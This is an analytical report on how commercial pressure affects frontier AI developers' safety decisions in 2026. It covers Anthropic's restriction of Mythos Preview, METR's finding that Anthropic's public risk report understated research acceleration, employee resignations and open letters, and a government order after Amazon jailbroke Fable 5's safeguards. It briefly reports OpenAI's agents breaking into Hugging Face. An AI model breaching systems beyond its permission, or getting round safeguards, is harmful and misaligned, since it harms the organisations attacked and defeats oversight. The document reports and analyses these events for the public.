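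In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg disclosed that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series, while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) doesn't connect the delay to an accident like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, which would make it better evidence of voluntary caution if safety was the real reason. But developers often postpone models because they perform poorly, and Meta would have found safety a more attractive explanation. The disclosure also helped Zuckerberg argue that companies could manage the danger themselves.

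### Mythos Preview and the price of restraint

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before any comparable accident had come to light. In spring 2026 it gave the model only to selected partners, because a model so good at finding weaknesses in software could help attackers. The partners could use it to repair their own systems first. Amodei was presumably referring to this decision when he said that the company had already passed a costly test of its principles.

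How much Anthropic gave up depends on what else it could do with its computers. According to Clubic, a French technology site, Amodei said in May that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter, while the company had planned its capacity for tenfold annual growth. When demand exceeds capacity, a company can use the computers that would have run a new model to serve customers with an older one.

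Suppose, using invented figures, that a group of chips earns $100 an hour running the older model and would earn $130 running Mythos. Withholding Mythos then costs $30 an hour, not $130. If Mythos needed so many more chips per answer that the group would earn only $90 running it, restricting it would be more profitable. Outsiders don't have the real figures, but a shortage of computing must have reduced the revenue lost by restricting Mythos.

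The restriction had other commercial benefits. It gave partners with early access a reason to work closely with Anthropic, and news of a model too dangerous to sell advertised the company's technical strength as well as its caution. The restriction was also temporary, and by June Anthropic had introduced the successor models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which soon became the subject of a government order. Anthropic's 2026 revenue shows no obvious damage from the restriction.

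The stated reason could still be true. A company short of chips would restrict the model whether or not it also worried about cyberattacks. But a company concerned only with chips could have sold access at a very high price to anyone willing to pay. Choosing customers by how they would use the model fits the safety explanation better, though large partners are also good customers.

Even when a developer keeps a model off the market, its staff can use it to write code and run experiments. Rivals then face a competitor that works faster with tools nobody else can buy. The race between developers can therefore speed up even when a model isn't sold, and the best evidence that this has happened comes from inside Anthropic.

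### A call to slow down and a doubling of pace

Amodei answered Coxon's resignation with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026. He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. He argued that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had become the main source of progress. He proposed independent evaluators embedded in the leading developers, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

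The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) supported a slowdown, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Nvidia sells the chips that a faster industry would buy. The developers gave up little by supporting a slowdown as long as no agreement limited their speed.

During the same weeks, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) was measuring the pace of AI R&D at Anthropic. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August, it studied internal data and interviewed roughly 15 staff. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, two weeks before the listing.

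METR estimated that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes these findings. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

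Employees who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If that were true across the company, the pace of progress should have more than doubled. METR considers such self-reports hard to interpret. People may overrate the help they get, or the help may speed up tasks that weren't holding the research back.

The acceleration means that Anthropic was racing while Amodei, its chief executive, described the race as too fast. That doesn't prove his essay was insincere, because most of the period METR measured came before he wrote it, and he had asked companies to slow down together. If the company has begun to pace itself, as he promised at the listing, a similar assessment in 2027 should find slower growth.

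#### What Anthropic told the public in August

METR also compared a risk report that Anthropic had published in August with the private version. Anthropic stated publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which sounded more certain than its private analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

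METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

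Karnofsky had warned of pressure to declare that a model lacked a relevant capability, and Anthropic had now leaned in that direction on a close call shortly before a record share sale. This is the nearest thing on record to a safety judgement shifting in the direction that financial pressure would push it. But the shift was slight. The public wording matched the company's central estimate, and Anthropic had given the private version to an evaluator who was free to disagree with it. A finding of faster progress might also have pleased some investors, who could see a company that improves its products twice as quickly as a better investment.

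An earlier review had also led to corrections. In May, METR (2026) published original and updated reviews of the same section of Anthropic's February report and expected the company to revise the public text accordingly.

#### Why most of the evidence is secret

METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Their agreement let Anthropic delete anything that wasn't already public, and let METR disclose that Anthropic had deleted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

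Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, defended the deletions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the material was "commercially sensitive" and that publishing it could also give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the deletions made METR's work harder to check. Either reason could explain the same deletions, so we can't tell from them which one mattered more. Anthropic's response to a regulator who asked to read the full report in confidence would reveal more, because sharing it that way wouldn't help a competitor.

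METR takes no payment from developers, though they give it access and free use of their models. This avoids the kind of fee that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat, but a developer still decides whether to invite METR back. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under terms that let Anthropic veto publication of their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They reported that the company deleted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A veto can still influence reviewers even if it is never used, because they know about it while they write.

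### The July 2026 safety index

Comparing companies is difficult when each case turns on private facts, so the Future of Life Institute grades them on a common scale. For its July 2026 AI Safety Index, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mainly on published policies, research and disclosures, along with a survey that five of the companies completed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported these results:

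- Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each.
- Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.
- xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.
- Existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very powerful AI under control, was the weakest category across the industry.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, and accused them of "moving the goalposts". In December 2025, eight of the twelve companies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including these four, had policies that contained conditions for halting development.

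Those four companies also took the top four places in the index. Only a company that has made a promise can weaken it, so a retreat doesn't make a developer less careful than one that never promised anything. But if four competitors loosened similar promises within a short period, a shared cause is more likely than four separate changes of mind, and competition is the obvious candidate. The index doesn't show how much of that competition is about money and how much is about fear of a less careful rival.

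Mistral, a French developer, objected that the method penalises open models. Its customers can adapt the models and add the safety controls they need, and outsiders can inspect them. The company also called it dangerous to let a few firms decide in private what is safe for everyone. The argument has some merit for ordinary uses, but customers who can add controls can also remove them. Mistral would also sell less if buyers thought open models were unsafe.

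Several of the graders share the institute's fears of catastrophe. A panel of sceptics might have ranked the companies in much the same order but given them all better marks. The grades also depend on disclosure, so a secretive company with good practices could score below an open one with worse practices. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, and three of the four failed.

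### What the public record leaves out

Companies have good reason to publicize their restraint but not their haste. Anthropic disclosed the paused training environments, and Zuckerberg disclosed the Muse delay. Journalists had to uncover the internal warning about HH, and a watchdog had to compare GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's rules. Someone who relied only on company statements would therefore overestimate the industry's caution, and someone who relied only on leaks would underestimate it.

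There are exceptions in both directions. OpenAI itself admitted that it had overridden its testers in April 2025, and a newspaper broke the news that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Leaks can also serve the company, since an employee may pass on a story of restraint with a manager's approval.

Releases that a company stops quietly are even harder to count. A safety team may persuade a manager to drop a feature before it has a name or a launch date, leaving nothing for a journalist to discover. The company may say nothing because an announcement would reveal a weakness in its model or show rivals what it had been working on.

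The public record of risky releases depends as much on which decisions become public as on what developers decided. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers consider 100 risky releases in a year, stop 40 and go ahead with 60. If they announce 5 of the 40 and journalists expose 15 of the 60, the public sees three hasty decisions for every careful one, although the true ratio is three to two. If developers instead announced 15 and journalists exposed 5, the industry would look careful.

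A developer may still be using a model internally that it hasn't released. The research acceleration that METR measured came from internal models that customers couldn't use. If a developer counted those models as examples of restraint, it would be taking credit for caution while using them to speed up its research.

METR's terms allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, without disclosing the evidence itself. Similar terms might offer a partial remedy by letting embedded evaluators publish, without naming the models, how many launches each developer had considered, delayed and cancelled on safety grounds, and how many it had approved over a safety team's objection.

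## What employees and former employees say

Employees know about some of the launches their company quietly cancels, and they hear the arguments over the ones that go ahead. Their accounts are good evidence of what they saw and heard, but weaker evidence of why their managers acted. Many of them also have money or a career that depends on what they say.

### The warnings of 2024

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2026) quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. He saw that shortage himself, and someone with access to OpenAI's records could check it against the company's promise to give the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, spread over four years. The remark about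 shiny products is his interpretation of what managers valued. They might have wanted revenue, or to stay ahead of Google. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, which gave him an interest in OpenAI's reputation, but Altman had already agreed with him that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". Six of them stayed anonymous, The Hill reported. They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, which any outsider could have argued. They also claimed from first-hand experience that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies themselves. They asked employers to stop banning criticism about risk and to support open debate. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and already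 had an anonymous hotline.

### Equity in return for silence

A few weeks before the letter, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. Employers often offer extra money for such a promise, but OpenAI was threatening to withdraw compensation for work already done. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, risking about $1.7 million, which was most of his family's wealth.

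Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained similar terms and carried his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI dropped the clause within days and released most former employees from their promises.

Because of these terms, the silence of people who left OpenAI before mid-2024 is almost no evidence that they were satisfied. A satisfied former employee and a worried one who wanted to keep their equity would both have said nothing.

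### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, left on 9 February. In the letter he reproduces in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He didn't say what the pressures were. They could have been commercial, but he found the same difficulty in himself and in society generally, and he praised his colleagues' willingness to make difficult decisions. He says confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing two internal documents in which he wrote about the subject. Anthropic told CNN it was grateful for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

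Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI the same week, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the *New York Times* that she didn't consider advertising wrong in itself and accepted that AI is expensive to run. But people tell the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, and she feared that a company earning money from their attention would face growing pressure to exploit what it knew. OpenAI had promised to label advertisements, keep them from influencing answers, and keep conversations private from advertisers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow those rules but doubted that later ones would.

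Her argument is more directly about money than Leike's or Sharma's, but it is mostly a forecast. When she suggested that OpenAI might already be putting engagement ahead of its principles, she relied on press reports rather than anything she had seen at work. Comparing OpenAI's advertising rules a few years from now with the ones it announced in 2026 would test her forecast.

### A letter that the employers endorsed

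On 28 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatures that day, and Willison reported 1,324 by early August. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and policy tools for slowing automated AI development if necessary. They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause.

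The signatories described "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down alone. The 70 who added comments disagreed about where the pressure comes from. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that commercial pressures "continue to compound" and that safety gets only momentary attention. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought that American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China was the larger threat. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he had seen how the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety", but he gave no example.

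Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Amodei signed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement is therefore poor evidence against the employers, since any accusation of misconduct would probably have been cut during drafting. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 people signed anonymously, including some at Anthropic and OpenAI. They may have feared for their careers or just disliked publicity.

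Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an estimate, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory signed the statement. Anthropic's staff may be more worried than Google's, or may have found it easier to sign because their chief executive had signed. Many employees may never have been asked, so the other 90% at Anthropic haven't necessarily rejected it.

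### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was among the first signatories. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he resigned with a series of posts that accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of irresponsibility. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and that staff had to stay for six before any of their shares vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so criticizing it could have cost him money. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that he was also leaving the industry, so he had no new employer there to please.

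People who give up money to speak are probably sincere, but they can still be wrong. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and could report first-hand mainly on what his colleagues believed. He said that senior researchers who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that he had heard colleagues at Anthropic call the next year or two "crunch time" for humanity. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and his warning that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" was a prediction.

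He found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest, according to a *Wall Street Journal* passage that Queally reproduces in *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI ‘Could Kill Us All’*. But he objected that no company can safely build AI that outperforms people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He attributed the company's haste to fear of less careful rivals, not to greed. He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify pressing on.

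Two senior employees who were still at Anthropic confirmed part of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He added that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Marks was describing the industry, and he didn't point to a decision that would have gone differently without commercial pressure.

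Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Amodei gave a fuller reply in his essay on pacing, published four days after the resignation.

### What staff stand to lose by speaking

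Anthropic's listing made its employees' shares worth a great deal, but the vesting schedule may be a bigger obstacle to speaking out than the share price. In an invented example, an engineer holds $4 million in vested shares and will receive another $6 million if she stays three more years. She would lose $40,000 on her vested shares if her criticism lowered the share price by 1%, but the whole $6 million if it led to her dismissal.

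A stock market listing can also free people to speak. Before a listing, employees who want cash usually have to wait for a company-organised sale, and OpenAI's rules once let it exclude former staff from such sales. Shareholders in a listed company can sell on the market once any temporary restrictions end, and then they no longer depend on the company's goodwill. We might therefore see more criticism from former Anthropic employees in 2027, even if nothing changes inside the company. But some staff have pledged shares to charity through a scheme in which Anthropic matches their gifts, according to the Los Angeles Times. They may worry that a scandal would reduce what their charities receive.

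Whistleblower laws mostly protect a person's job. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act. These employees can report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon trained models, so he probably wouldn't have been covered. Even if he had been, the law wouldn't have protected him for posting on social media.

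Anthropic's employees gained another protection when the company went public. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people at listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to their supervisors, a federal agency or Congress. An employee could rely on it if they believed that Anthropic had misled investors about its safeguards, but not if they thought that the company had accurately described a reckless plan.

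According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy after media pressure. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Meta's written policy a reasonable score but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They were presumably referring to the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive whom Meta took to arbitration over a memoir that criticized the company.

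### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign in protest are more worried than those who stay, so their views can't show what a typical employee thinks. Those who stay may be less worried, or they may have more to lose.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are gravely worried. In a year, 10% of the worried employees and 5% of the others leave, which makes 20 worried leavers and 40 others. If a quarter of the worried leavers speak publicly and the others have no reason to, the public hears from five former employees, all of them alarmed, although 80% of the company's employees were not. If 1% of the 180 worried employees who remain also speak out, that adds about two voices. A company with 400 worried employees who were half as likely to speak out could produce the same seven warnings, so we can't tell from the number of warnings how common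 the worry is.

Audiences add a further bias. Fortune compared the reach of similar statements and found that Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's letter about 1 million in its first two days, while Coxon's posts passed 100 million within days. A post by a researcher who left because she was bored would probably have spread much less.

Selection bias matters much less for claims that someone can check. Kokotajlo may have been unusual among employees, but documents confirmed OpenAI's exit terms.

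### The missing survey

A survey with a known sample could correct for some of this. No published survey appears to ask frontier developers' staff about commercial pressure and report how many people it reached and how many replied. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, has opened an anonymous survey of employees at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about how they experience and report risks, but it has not yet published the results. AIWI doesn't plan to compare companies, which removes one reason for staff to flatter or punish an employer.

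Existing evidence comes from interviews or from broader groups of researchers. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report for the US government whose writers heard serious concerns from workers at leading developers. Interviews like these show that some employees were worried, but not how many.

The AI Impacts survey of 2022 is more systematic, but it asked about danger, not money. It invited roughly 4,300 researchers who had published at two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 (about 17%) replied. Asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the typical respondent said 5%. When the question specified that people would lose control of advanced AI, the figure was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second figure shouldn't be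 higher than the first. Answers to questions about commercial pressure might depend on wording just as much. A better question would be whether staff had personally seen a safety test shortened to meet a launch date, and how often.

### Staff who credit commercial success

Some people inside the companies think commercial success has helped safety. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the company wanted to show it is "possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", so that its rivals would compete on safety too. A spokesperson's job is to present the company well, but Sharma's letter supports part of this claim. The achievements he was proud of included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that Anthropic had put into use, and researchers without a widely used product would have had nowhere to deploy them.

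Better models can also speed up research. Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in his comment on "Pacing the Frontier" that Claude now runs experiments for him faster than he ever could alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that more powerful AI is needed to make its successors safe. Both men still signed the statement, because the same tools also speed up the work that creates the danger. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams already "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months."

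Success also changes who works at a company. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Many early employees joined because they feared AI, but someone who joins a company worth a trillion dollars may simply want a good job.

Safety research benefits from revenue only if enough of the money and computing power reaches it. Leike's team ran short of computing power while OpenAI was growing quickly, so growth doesn't guarantee safety research a larger share. If developers published the percentage of their computing power used for safety research each year, outsiders could check whether it rises with revenue.

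## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, three days after their release. Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, gave the warning that prompted the decision. Officials said they were alarmed about cyberattacks. Others suspected a grudge against Anthropic, a manoeuvre by a rival or an attempt to control the company. These explanations predict different behaviour, and enough of the episode became public to check some of the predictions.

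### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, meant for the general public, had safeguards to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners, as it had with Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and nobody objected.

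Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) give the times of the main events on 12 June:

| Date and Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak |
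| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Accounts differ on how Amazon came to tell officials about the jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two sources familiar with Amazon who said that Jassy mentioned it on a call arranged to discuss something else, and that officials urged him to tell Bessent. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for a test and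 Jassy passed on the result when he next spoke to them. Amazon said only that governments often consult it about security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directive required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. President Trump had approved the directive, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

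The two sides disagree about the hours before the directive. Officials say they spent much of Friday asking Anthropic to act. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Amodei refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw Fable. A source familiar with Anthropic says the company had no earlier warning of a national security threat. Anthropic could hardly have built and tested a new safeguard in 90 minutes, so in practice it could only withdraw the models or wait for an order. However, the directive arrived almost three hours after the deadline, which somewhat supports the officials' claim that they used it as a last resort.

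Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, held calls with Anthropic that Saturday, Quartz (2026) reported, and senior technical staff from the company flew to Washington. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. The government first eased the controls on 26 June, when it let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the remaining controls four days later, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the jailbreak and made new commitments to the government.

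### What Amazon and Anthropic had at stake

Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic. As aicentral's *Investor and Informant* points out, Amazon also rents computing power to Anthropic, under a $100 billion commitment from April 2026, and sells competing AI models through its cloud service Bedrock. The UK's competition authority looked at these overlapping roles in 2024 and allowed the partnership to continue.

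The shutdown could reduce the value of Amazon's investment in Anthropic, and Amazon's cloud business would lose sales of Fable, but it might sell more of the other models. A recent funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If Amazon owned 10% of the company (an invented figure) and the order reduced Anthropic's value by 5%, Amazon would lose about $4.8 billion. To gain overall, it would need to earn more than that in extra profit from other models, and some of Fable's customers would go to Google or Microsoft instead.

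Anthropic had just raised $65 billion and had filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier in June. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order could make investors doubt whether the company could stay at the cutting edge. A voluntary recall might have made them doubt its safeguards too. Anthropic therefore had a strong financial reason to consider the jailbreak minor, and Sacks accused it of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

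### Whether the evidence justified the order

Because of Anthropic's interest, outside opinions of the jailbreak matter more than its own. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She thought Fable had done ordinary defensive work that security staff need from any AI model. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* reproduced by Willison (2026). But Anthropic had given her the report and had chosen her, much as the Gujarat plants chose their own auditors.

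SC Media reported that more than 100 security professionals reached a similar conclusion in an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross. They wrote that models of the Mythos class were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting weaknesses, and that several other models could do what Amazon had got Fable to do. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that only the restricted Mythos models could turn such results into fully autonomous attacks. The signatories had an interest too, since many of them might want to use Fable themselves, but their number makes it less likely that Moussouris's opinion was an outlier.

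Anthropic later published its own comparison in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in which many less capable models found the same weaknesses. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had tried its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, experts in Lutnick's own department thought well of the safeguards whose failure had prompted his order, but only Anthropic's account of their opinion is public.

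The government hasn't published any technical evidence. An official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they hadn't reached Mythos's level. On this view, the main danger was what the model could do without its remaining safeguards, more than what the jailbreak had already produced. Anthropic had called the underlying model too dangerous for general release, and Amazon had found a gap in its safeguards within two days. An official who didn't know what else the jailbreak method might unlock would have had a reason to act before finding out.

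Anthropic answered that no developer can yet make a model immune to narrow jailbreaks, and that finding one is little evidence of a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It said nobody had found a universal one. The critics showed that this jailbreak had done little harm, but they couldn't show how likely a worse one was. A cautious official and a confident engineer could accept the same test results and still disagree about the order.

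The new safeguard, an automated filter, blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also rejects more harmless requests. Kahn reported that Moussouris had argued nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and any attempt would make the model less useful to defenders. She was right that a fix would make the model less useful, but too pessimistic about whether one was possible. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the problem when it could have paused access and fixed it. Anthropic built the filter in less than three weeks, which supports that complaint.

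### Alarm about cyberattacks

If officials issued the order out of alarm, they should have been worried before Amazon's call, and the order's terms should fit the danger they described. They should also have treated equally dangerous models alike and lifted the restrictions once the danger was under control.

The worry began earlier. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked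 group had used Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the order, and nobody has published evidence for the suspicion.

These concerns explain parts of the order that the jailbreak can't. Mythos 5's users were already vetted and had a model with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards was no reason to restrict Mythos as well. A fear that the wrong foreign organisations had access to Mythos would be a reason to restrict it, and would also explain why only US organisations got it back on 26 June.

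Even so, the order was badly matched to either danger. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while the company's British and Canadian researchers could not. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California called the order "not well thought-out" (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*). Officials may have used export controls because they were quick. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that a letter of this kind doesn't need the review by other departments that a licence application does (S&P Global, 2026).

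Whether the government treated AI companies equally is hard to judge from one case. It didn't restrict GPT-5.5 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, although both could reproduce Amazon's results. That looks inconsistent if the results were the problem. It is easier to explain if officials feared the full abilities of Mythos, which they believed no other model on the market had. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests its concern wasn't only about Anthropic, although a request is milder than an order.

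### Hostility left by the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration and now criticises its treatment of Anthropic, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks, the former AI czar who made the "woke AI" accusation, had also accused Anthropic of scaring people to shape regulation. He denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

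Hostility to Anthropic doesn't seem to have been the main motive. Bessent, who took Jassy's warning, wasn't one of the company's known enemies. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) quotes a source who called him "the more reasonable actor" compared with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. In April, Bessent had joined a meeting between Amodei and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, which Mills reported as a sign of a thaw. The controls also ended after 18 days, well before the November listing, although officials could have done the company much more harm by keeping them in place until then.

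Yet some officials seem to have let politics affect how they treated the technical evidence. Kahn relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have worsened tensions and contributed to the controls. Her politics are irrelevant to whether she read Amazon's report correctly. If the source was right, hostility may have made officials quicker to dismiss her reassuring opinion, even though hostility hadn't caused their initial alarm.

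Distrust could also have shortened the deadline. Officials who disliked Anthropic would have been less likely to believe Amodei when he said the flaw was minor. To know whether distrust changed the decision, we'd need to know how they would have treated a company they liked after a similar warning about an equally capable model, but they said no other model on the market was as capable.

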